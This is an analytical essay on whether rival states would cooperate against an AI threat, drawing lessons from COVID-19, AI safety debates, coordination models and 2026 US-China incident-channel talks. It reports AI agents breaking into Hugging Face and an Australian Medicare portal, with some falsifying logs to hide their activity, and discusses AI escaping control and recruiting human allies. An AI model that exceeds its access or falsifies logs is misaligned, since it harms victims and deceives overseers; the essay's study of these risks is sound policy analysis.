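COVID-19 is a useful guide to how governments behave when helping foreigners means giving up protection at home. It is a poorer guide to an AI threat, because that danger would come from a technology that governments and companies want, and some of the defences would be much easier to share than vaccine. People who draw a pessimistic lesson from the pandemic usually reason as follows:

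1. States failed to unite against a visible danger that threatened all of them.
2. An AI threat would be at least as hard to meet together.
3. So nobody should count on states to unite against an AI threat.

The record supports the opening claim only in part, since governments did cooperate when it required little sacrifice. Most of the published debate is about whether cooperation on AI would be at least as hard. The conclusion is modest enough that someone who gave rivals an even chance of cooperating would accept it without any evidence from COVID-19. The pandemic is more useful for deciding how to divide effort between treaties and defences that work without them.

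### Experience, warnings and consensus

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made an early version of the argument in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). "Takeoff" is the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. She uses a definition from another researcher, Paul Christiano, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

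Many people expect a slow AI takeoff to be safer because society could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem. Krakovna argues that the pandemic offered all these advantages and that most institutions wasted them. The lessons of SARS did not apply well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms, and most Western governments wasted at least a month of warning. People were still calling the virus "just like the flu" in March 2020, so a government that acted in time risked looking hysterical.

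She expects similar trouble with AI. Methods that work on weaker systems may fail on more general ones, and sceptics may keep dismissing each advance as not real AI. Preparing for a pandemic was cheap and the risk was widely recognised, so she takes the failure to prepare as a bad sign for AI, a danger that is harder to picture. She doubts that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve first.

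In an update written after Omicron appeared, Krakovna still endorsed the comparison. Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas, and Britain and Canada had banned travel over Omicron when it was already spreading at home. She knew of no significant new attempt to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though the pandemic might have started in a laboratory. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice and might learn from disasters caused by limited AI systems.

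Most of these failures had little to do with rivalry. Britain did not delay its lockdown to gain something at France's expense. Her examples bear less directly on unity, because governments cannot unite against a danger they do not yet take seriously. She also told a commenter that the response to COVID-19 had changed her assessment of AI risk only slightly.

### Politics and near misses

That commenter was Wei Dai, a computer engineer, who expected AI risk to become politicised. He wrote that dangerous AI systems would easily find human "allies" who would help to prevent an effective response. The pandemic makes this easy to believe. Masks and vaccines became political causes in many countries even though almost nobody wanted the virus to spread, whereas an AI system would have customers, shareholders and perhaps a defence ministry that relied on it. But Dai was already pessimistic before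 2020, and said that COVID-19 had only filled in details of how institutions were likely to fail.

In *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, presents a dialogue with an optimist about nuclear weapons. Shlegeris points to the many near misses and concludes that people probably can't be trusted with extremely dangerous technology. The optimist replies that no nuclear weapon has gone off in war or by accident since 1945. When Shlegeris cites climate change, state bioweapons programmes and COVID-19 as failures, the optimist answers that humanity would do better when the stakes are really high. Shlegeris sees no reason to believe this, because he thinks countries did not handle nuclear weapons noticeably better than lesser problems.

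Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, mostly took the optimist's side in the comments. He thought the absence of truly terrible failures suggested that something prevents them, even if nobody knows what. One objection is that survival proves little, because nobody would be left to observe a disaster that killed everyone. But a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of witnesses, and no man-made disaster has killed that many. The Second World War killed about 2%.

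That is a fair reason to distrust stories of near misses, but it does not show that rivals unite. Fear of retaliation may have prevented nuclear war without much cooperation, and nobody can deter a virus. It is at best uncertain whether deterrence would work on an AI system that its operators can't control.

### Slow development or sudden emergency

Shah also replied directly to Krakovna that most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. He said this was too slow for the virus but would be fast enough for AI if governments had several years to make the important decisions. He admitted that a slow takeoff might never produce the sense of crisis that made governments hurry in 2020.

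Shah also argued that the aim with AI is to learn from failures in weaker systems and so prevent dangerous ones, whereas governments in 2020 were trying to limit a disease that already existed. By that reasoning, the fair comparison would be with what governments had done about pandemics before COVID-19 appeared. Finally, he argued that the pandemic had raised many new problems, while the underlying causes of AI failures would stay much the same. He partly withdrew this last argument after another commenter pointed out that governments had also failed at familiar tasks.

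His point about time applies to agreements that governments make in advance, but not once a system has escaped and is spreading, because they might then have only hours to act. It is also unclear whether years of warning would help, since many governments had years to stockpile masks before 2020 and did not.

Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, thought the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff than a slow one. He argued that the virus appeared without warning, while in a slow takeoff AI would already be doing a lot of the world's work and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. He thought COVID-19 was less obvious because it took months of data analysis to establish that it was worse than seasonal flu, and it mainly killed old people. Another commenter answered that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had given plenty of warning.

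Krakovna accepted part of Barnett's objection. She suggested that the response in 2020 was most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, and that the world's poor preparation before then was most relevant to a slower one. The response is also more relevant than the preparation to a threat that spreads within hours. But Krakovna doubted that people would agree about the danger even if AI's effects were obvious. If every home had a robot, she said, some people would worry more about general AI, and others would say that their robot had never tried to take over the world.

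Sharmake Farah's *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* draws on the whole pandemic to predict a lot of misinformation and a series of partial solutions, but neither a ban on general AI nor the worst disasters that AI safety researchers fear. The world failed to eradicate COVID-19 even though it was "essentially pure threat", so Farah expects people to keep general AI, which also has benefits, even after it has killed millions.

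This argument relies too heavily on the virus. COVID-19 was hard to eradicate largely because it spread so easily, whereas an advanced AI system needs computers that somebody owns and powers. Farah also excludes cases in which AI takes control within hours, days or weeks, which are among those a government would most need to prepare for. A commenter added that the median outcome might itself be extinction. Past crises may show how well people typically respond, but not how much harm a typical response would allow when the danger is different. Farah's remark about benefits is more useful than his forecast, because governments might refuse to stop an AI system for the sake of its benefits, a reason they would not have had with a virus.

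### Could a crisis lead to agreement?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, contains the most detailed recent use of the pandemic as a precedent. It presents the response to COVID-19 as a mistake that governments could avoid repeating. Wilkinson and colleagues consider binding global coordination on AI close to impossible at present, mainly because the United States and China put national advantage first. They think a serious AI crisis might change that, and compare COVID-19 with two other crises to find out under what conditions.

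The financial crisis of 2007–08 struck all the major economies at once, and experts understood how trouble spread between banks. Central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Governments later created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world financial system, and agreed on new rules for how much capital banks must hold.

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Private companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre shared information informally, and a researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a domain name. Britain improved its defences afterwards, but the attack led to few international rules because no international body was responsible for dealing with such incidents.

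COVID-19 had the scale and urgency to bring governments together. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the failure to unite on the dispute over the virus's origin, the politicisation of experts, the weakness of the WHO and the ease with which governments could blame one another. They infer that an AI crisis would be most likely to produce a lasting agreement if nobody could deny what had happened, if it harmed all major powers about equally, and if it occurred in a field with respected experts and working institutions.

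These conditions are plausible, but three crises can hardly test them, especially as they were chosen partly because the responses differed. The WHO already existed and had binding rules, so the condition must be that the institution is strong enough, which is much easier to judge after a crisis. COVID-19 also threatened every major power in the spring of 2020. The harm became more unequal once some countries had vaccines, and something similar could happen in an AI crisis if one power had better defences.

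The WannaCry ransomware is the closest of the three to a fast-moving AI threat, though it had a simple off switch, which a more capable system might lack. Governments had no time to negotiate, and the response depended on people who already had the skills and knew whom to call. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend preparing emergency contacts and draft treaties in advance. One precedent is a 2016 agreement to phase down certain greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. American officials had drafted the text years before other governments were ready to accept it.

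Others doubt that the world would make good use of a crisis. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, even the harm COVID-19 did has not led to adequate preventive measures, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and cleaning the air in buildings. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related complaint that AI companies retrain a misbehaving system until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Chatbots were still flattering their users in August 2025, months after reports had linked the flattery to psychosis and suicide. Agreement on what happened is one of Chatham House's conditions, and governments will find it harder to reach if developers can't explain a failure.

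### The two dangers compared

The table compares COVID-19 with an AI system outside its operators' control. The last column shows how each difference would likely affect the chance that rival states act together.

| Feature | COVID-19 | Fast-moving AI threat | Joint action, compared with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Spread over weeks and months | Hours to months | Harder, with less time to negotiate |
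| Lethality | Killed a small share of those infected | Anything from minor damage to extinction | Unclear |
| Visibility | Tests and deaths soon revealed it, though many people doubted it | Might be obvious, or stay hidden in computer networks | Probably harder |
| Adaptation | Mutated without foresight | Might change tactics in response to defences | Harder, unless it is openly hostile |
| Value of the source | None to most people | Great commercial and military value | Harder |
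| Excludability of protection | High for masks and vaccine | Low for published warnings and software fixes, high for computing power | Easier for some defences |
| Parties that must agree | Nearly all governments, to stop the spread | At first a few companies and their governments | Easier, until many others can build such systems |
| A second attempt | Possible with each wave or variant | Perhaps impossible after a complete loss of control | Harder, with less chance to learn |

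One difference could outweigh all the rest, so counting the rows would be misleading. The most important differences are probably how valuable the source of the threat is and whether protection can be withheld from others, since these largely determine what a government would have to give up.

A software fix is more like a virus genome than a vaccine dose, because it can be copied. An American company could send one to Chinese hospitals without leaving any American hospital unprotected. Delivery can still fail, as it did with vaccines in countries short of nurses and freezers. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the attack exploited, but many organisations, including parts of the National Health Service, had not installed it. A government may also keep a flaw secret in the hope of using it against a rival.

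A country would give up much more by stopping the development or use of a powerful AI system than by eliminating a virus. No government lost revenue when a virus disappeared, but shutting down a leading AI system could hurt the economy and armed forces of the country that owned it. The dispute over the virus's origin may be the closest parallel from the pandemic. Kenneth Rogoff, an economist writing for interest.co.nz, compares an AI incident with the unproven theory that the virus escaped from a Wuhan laboratory, and blames human error and hubris in both cases. A government whose own company had lost control of an AI system would fear blame much as China did, and might say little when other countries most needed a warning.

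Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, gives the small number of parties as her main reason for optimism in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). She does not discuss COVID-19. She observes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk while they compete to build it, and asks what would stop them from agreeing to pause. China's leader would have to agree too, but she wonders whether anyone has seriously tried to persuade him.

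The question is worth asking because people often call such an agreement infeasible without explaining why. But having few parties does not guarantee agreement. In 2020, two governments delayed a ceasefire resolution for a hundred days over a reference to the WHO, when far less was at stake than the lead in AI. Company heads also cannot bind their governments or future competitors.

An AI system's ability to adapt could help or hinder cooperation. A system that openly attacked several countries would resemble the alien invaders in Reagan's speech and might quickly unite rivals. But a system that could plan might avoid looking hostile, or offer one government an advantage over another, and so gain the human allies Dai feared.

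### Learning before the first emergency

Governments built their health and nuclear safety regimes over decades, often by learning from failures. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that this kind of learning may be unacceptable or impossible with AI, because the harm could be so severe and the time to respond so short. It is also less clear what counts as an emergency with AI than with a pandemic. If a model copied itself outside its company's computers but failed to make itself more capable, officials might disagree about whether an emergency had begun.

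Uncertainty of this kind can prevent cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When players do not know how much is needed, contributions collapse, even among those who would prefer to cooperate.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose ten players can each pay 10 into a fund, everyone knows that it must reach 100 to prevent a disaster, and nine have paid. The tenth player's payment would prevent the disaster, so it is worth making if the disaster would cost that player more than 10. Now suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150. The same payment reduces the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points, so it is worth making only if the disaster would cost the player more than 100. A government that does not know how much restraint would make AI safe faces a similar choice.

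Mengesha proposes a public register in which companies, governments and operators of vital infrastructure would record what they would do in specified emergencies, so that each could plan around the others' intentions. One of his models is the reporting deadlines in the International Health Regulations (IHR). Governments can delay those deadlines by prolonging their assessments, so a register of plans for AI would need triggers that outsiders could check.

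### Would a deadlier threat unite rivals?

The optimist in Shlegeris's dialogue thinks people would coordinate better if more were at stake. A commenter on the dialogue framed the disagreement as a question of whether people match their effort to the danger. If they do, their poor record on lesser problems is no cause for alarm. If they are instead like a toddler who can't recognise danger, how badly they get hurt depends mainly on what is in the room.

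In Park and Tegmark's coalition model, a deadlier threat makes winning more valuable, so more governments should join if joining requires no greater sacrifice. But if joining means giving up a defence, the sacrifice also grows, because that defence is worth more against a deadlier threat.

If the disease in the earlier example of two countries and one supply of vaccine were ten times as deadly, sharing would result in 45,000 additional deaths in country A instead of 4,500, and save 1.8 million people in country B instead of 180,000. Sharing would still save 40 foreigners for each citizen lost. If a new variant were also ten times as deadly, sharing would still have to reduce the chance of that variant by 4.5 percentage points before A benefited. The balance would be the same, but a president would find 45,000 deaths at home much harder to defend than 4,500.

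The pandemic offers some support for both sides. In the spring of 2020, more and more countries restricted exports of medical goods in the same weeks that the Federal Reserve opened its dollar swap lines to more countries. Fear increased hoarding of scarce goods and sped up cooperation that required little sacrifice.

With AI, much depends on whether leaders think they could win by pressing ahead alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a trust dilemma, not a Prisoners' Dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, but races if it expects the other to race.

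Suppose that a country values the outcomes as follows: 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

4p ≥ 3p + 1(1 − p),

or when p is at least 50%. Now suppose that racing is more dangerous, and halve its value to 1.5 alone and 0.5 together. Holding back then pays if p is at least 17%, so the countries need much less trust. But if leaders believe that racing alone would be worth 5 to them, they race even when they are sure that the rival will hold back.

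Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI race would increase the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and would undermine liberal democracy. A leader who accepts this should see the race as self-defeating, but one who thinks the main danger is a rival's victory will race harder as AI becomes more powerful. A deadlier AI threat would therefore be most likely to unite states if they agreed that the danger came from the AI itself and could share the defence. If only the leading state in AI had a good defence, states would have another reason to race.

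### How far should the record change a forecast?

Bayes' rule, the odds formula that earlier helped to weigh China's secrecy, can also show how much the pandemic should affect someone's forecast.

Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that rivals would cooperate against an AI threat, which means odds of 1, and sees COVID-19 as a very similar test. They might put the chance of a record as poor as that of COVID-19 at 0.3 if rivals would cooperate on AI and 0.8 if rivals would not. Multiplying the old odds by 0.3 / 0.8 gives new odds of 0.375, so the forecast falls from 50% to 27%.

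Someone who thinks the differences matter more might choose 0.6 and 0.7. Governments that would share a software fix might still hoard vaccine, so the record is almost equally likely in either world. The forecast falls only to 46%. All these numbers are illustrative, but they show that the argument depends mostly on how similar the two dangers are. Learning exactly how many doses each country bought would make little difference.

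| Chance of cooperation before COVID-19 | After, if the analogy is strong (0.3 and 0.8) | After, if the analogy is weak (0.6 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 18% |
| 50% | 27% | 46% |
| 80% | 60% | 77% |

A starting estimate of the chance that states will cooperate should come from other precedents, and people choose different ones. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* lists the ozone layer, climate change, nuclear proliferation and even infectious disease as shared threats on which rival states have worked together. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments on both sides of the Cold War agreed within months on treaties to warn and help one another. They could negotiate at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and there was little doubt about the source of the radiation over Europe. But the treaties did not require anyone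 to give up a reactor, so they are better evidence about sharing warnings than about halting a valuable technology.

A commenter on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* defends giving COVID-19 substantial weight, without claiming that one failure proves governments incapable of handling AI. The commenter thinks there may be no further chance to observe governments in a situation this similar. That is a good reason to use the evidence, but it does not make evidence from a single pandemic any stronger.

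Counting each episode of the COVID-19 response as separate evidence would exaggerate what the response shows about an AI threat. In the comparison of fourteen episodes, cooperation failed in seven. Applying the weak likelihoods, 0.6 and 0.7, to each failure would lower a 50% probability to about 25%. But the failures were not independent, and the calculation leaves out the seven successes.

Sharing a warning and giving up a valuable system are different kinds of cooperation, so they need separate forecasts. Vaccine hoarding is the more relevant precedent for a pause in AI development, and it should lower the forecast for one. The free exchange of virus genomes is a better guide to whether rivals would share software fixes. Suppose that exchange had an 80% chance of happening if rivals would share fixes and a 60% chance if they would not. It would then raise a 50% estimate that they would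 share fixes to 57%.

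## How have states handled AI incidents that crossed borders?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computer systems, at least one of them in another country. These incidents are a limited test of the comparison with COVID-19, because they did far less harm than a pandemic and involved companies and allies more than rival states. In the clearest case, an American company took 84 days to warn the foreign government concerned. The United States and China have since agreed to alert each other to serious incidents, but have not explained publicly how the alerts would work.

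### Eighty-four days

On 18 June an agent built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. China took only slightly longer to report SARS, while South Africa reported Omicron in 15 days.

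More than half of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the incident. It found out sometime in August, 44 to 74 days in, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia.

A company that has not noticed what its own agent did is like a health ministry without laboratories. It has failed seriously, but it has not concealed anything. OpenAI's delay after it knew is harder to excuse. The company may have needed time to work out which files the agent had reached, and a hasty warning can be wrong. But Australian officials could have started their own checks after a provisional notice, like the one states are expected to give in an outbreak under the International Health Regulations (IHR).

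### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for developers around the world. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the incident report it published in August. VOA, summarising a Reuters report, says that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

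The public therefore learned of this attack from the victim, three days after it ended. A country that reports a new disease risks travel bans because it is usually both the first victim and the apparent source. In an AI incident, the victim and the source may be different parties, and the victim then has less reason to keep quiet. But companies sometimes hide break-ins because they fear losing customers, and victims cannot report intrusions they have not noticed.

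US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that OpenAI's management was responsible, not "a group of agents", according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He added that AI laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked. He was speaking just after talks with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and named runaway agents among the risks on which he wanted a common understanding.

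### What the law requires

Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents. The table compares these laws with the duty the IHR place on governments in an outbreak.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | AI developer to the state's emergency office | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
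| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | AI developer to the state | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | AI developer to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| IHR | Government to the WHO | 24 hours after the government assesses the event |

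OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least 10 days before telling Australia, which is longer than New York's limit or the EU code's limit for a serious breach. It met California's 15-day limit only if it discovered the intrusion on or after 26 August.

These limits probably did not apply to the Medicare intrusion. New York's law was not yet in force. California's law mainly covers incidents that injure or kill people or that involve a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that reads someone else's files normally does not injure anyone or create a risk on that scale. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, so the falsified logs in the Hugging Face attack come closer to meeting its definition.

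A larger gap is that none of these laws requires anyone to tell a country such as Australia about an incident. A company could report to California officials on time without telling the Australian government. There is no worldwide duty to report AI incidents like the one in the IHR, and no body like the WHO to receive reports and pass them on. The laws' time limits also start only when a company discovers an incident or decides that one occurred. China used a similar weakness in the IHR in January 2020, and an AI company that looks less hard for incidents has more time before it must report them.

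### One agreement, two texts

The United States and China reached an agreement on AI at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House published its account late on 25 September, and Beijing published its own the next day. In the passages printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments said they had agreed on a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and on "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

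The US and China differ most visibly over what to call the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use his term, and called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese text calls them the AI Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

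In 2020, disputes over wording blocked a G7 statement and delayed the UN ceasefire resolution. This time each government used the word it preferred and went ahead, which was easier because neither word blamed anyone.

The two countries had already held a first session. According to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and He set up the dialogue within their existing trade consultations and exchanged views on AI during the talks of 20 to 23 September. This arrangement gives officials more reason to keep their word, because they expect to meet again, but it also ties a safety measure to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027.

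### What nobody has defined

The White House did not say what would count as an incident under the US-China agreement (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). It is also unclear what the two governments would have to tell each other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and who would be at each end of the channel (AFP, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

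Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

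A low threshold gives earlier warning, but the sender has to admit more failures, and each notice may reveal a weakness that the recipient's spies could use. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. He also notes that each government must first make its own companies report incidents, since it cannot share information it does not have.

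A prompt message can also help show that an incident was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the hotline in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that an AI intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Suppose Chinese officials think an accident and an attack equally likely. They also think Washington would send an early notice in 90% of accidents but only 30% of attacks, because a notice would help China find the intruder. An early notice then raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 75%. If they expect a message sent only after China complains in 90% of accidents and 80% of attacks, it raises the probability only to 53%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a hotline that works after 84 days would be of little use in a crisis.

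### November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

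VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that he gave no start date and no details of how the two sides would handle alerts.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither leader announced a major breakthrough.

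Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would go beyond the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the new understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Because the promise is unwritten and described by one side, it is difficult to check and could easily be forgotten.

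The leaders' conversation was not the formal exchange agreed in September. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two governments had set the next round for 27 November. Whether that round took place is unconfirmed.

### Is the hotline progress?

LaRoche called the hotline "a step in the right direction". Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no great breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could support later cooperation. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the most realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

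Others see less room for cooperation to grow. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, said the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the United States leads in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both are reluctant to hold back. Chan called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

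These views are compatible, because a hotline can work between governments that agree on almost nothing else, as the one between Washington and Moscow did after 1963. The evidence so far mostly supports the sceptics. The two governments have agreed to talk and to build a channel, but nobody outside them can say whether it exists. An earlier official dialogue on AI met in Geneva in May 2024 and did not meet again under Biden. A confirmed meeting in November would at least have taken the new dialogue further than that.

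### Reasons to hold back

Trump does not want the talks to slow American companies down. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" but also said "we have to watch it". Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, welcomed dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance".

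China says it wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, alongside its talks with the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Kratsios rejects worldwide control of that kind. Other countries where an agent might turn up, such as Australia, would therefore get a warning from the bilateral talks only if China or the United States chose to pass one on.

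Beijing also has reason to wonder whether safety talks are meant to keep it behind. Chinese officials have long described American technology controls as containment. In May, Bessent said he did not think Washington would be discussing AI with China if China were ahead. He wanted to build "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chan likewise thinks confidence in the American lead gives Trump more freedom to approve the talks. If both are right, the talks could get harder to sustain just as China catches up and its systems become more dangerous.

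The dispute over chips makes the suspicion worse. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, analysts said Beijing was ready to answer further restrictions in kind.

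Washington could defend the chip controls as a safety measure, since a rival with fewer chips can build fewer powerful AI systems. To Beijing, a government that offers to share testing methods while restricting computing power looks much like one that shares public health advice but keeps its vaccines for itself.

### How much of 2020 recurred?

The agreement fits the pandemic's most consistent pattern, in which governments cooperated when they had to sacrifice little. Washington and Beijing quickly agreed on a meeting and a telephone line, which required neither to give up chips, revenue or military advantage. They kept fighting over chips, where each would have to give something up. The late warning to Australia is a looser parallel, because a company caused the delay and no government appears to have gained from it.

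The United States and China did better in one respect than they had during COVID-19. In 2020 they took a hundred days to agree on a ceasefire resolution, while people were already dying. In 2026 they announced an incident channel 74 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, before any AI accident was known to have done serious damage in either country. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House recommend preparing emergency contacts in advance. The announcement was a start, although announcing a channel is much easier than making sure officials answer it at any hour.

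Neither incident showed what happens when a country has to admit a dangerous failure to a rival. OpenAI and Hugging Face are American, and the portal belonged to an ally. Bessent could blame OpenAI's managers without blaming his own government. Beijing could not so easily blame someone else over Wuhan, because the state ran the suspected laboratory and was supposed to police the market. If a Chinese company's AI agent entered an American hospital's network, many people in Washington would suspect the Chinese state. Knowing this, the company's officials might hesitate to report the accident even to Beijing.

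### Who gets the best defences?

AI models that find flaws in software can help defenders fix those flaws or help attackers exploit them, so the companies that make the strongest models have limited who may use this capability. OpenAI said in September that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

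The American government has helped its own institutions first. In May, Bessent said the Treasury had been working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they repaired vulnerabilities, and would then do the same with regional and community banks. He was discussing Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, and expected similar leaps from Google and OpenAI.

Within one country, this order resembles a sensible vaccination plan, because the failure of a giant bank would hurt far more people than that of a small one, just as losing a nurse harms others besides the nurse. Across borders, it is more like vaccine distribution in early 2021, when a country's place in the queue depended largely on who its suppliers were.

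Some access to AI models has crossed borders. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, but to measure the model's dangers, not to defend British hospitals. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so a Chinese bank could not buy even the ordinary versions from them. It is much less clear how many banks and hospitals in poorer countries could get the strongest tools if they asked.

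The comparison with vaccines is also weaker because a tool that finds flaws in a rival's power grid can be used against people who lack it, unlike a vaccine. Limiting access to such tools is therefore easier to justify than buying five doses of vaccine per person, though the justification weakens as rivals and criminals obtain their own tools.

Defenders without the tools can also benefit from them, because a repair to widely used software can go to everyone who runs it, but fixing a bank's private software helps only that bank. Anthropic's public count of suspected flaws had reached 37,966 by November, of which 6,009 were confirmed as valid, according to an EconoTimes headline. Many of the rest may still be unchecked.

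Early access can still leave outsiders worse off. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then target anyone who has not installed it. A large bank that received the fix a month early is safe by the time it is published, but a provincial hospital with one computer technician may need weeks to install it. During those weeks, the hospital is in more danger than before anyone found the flaw.
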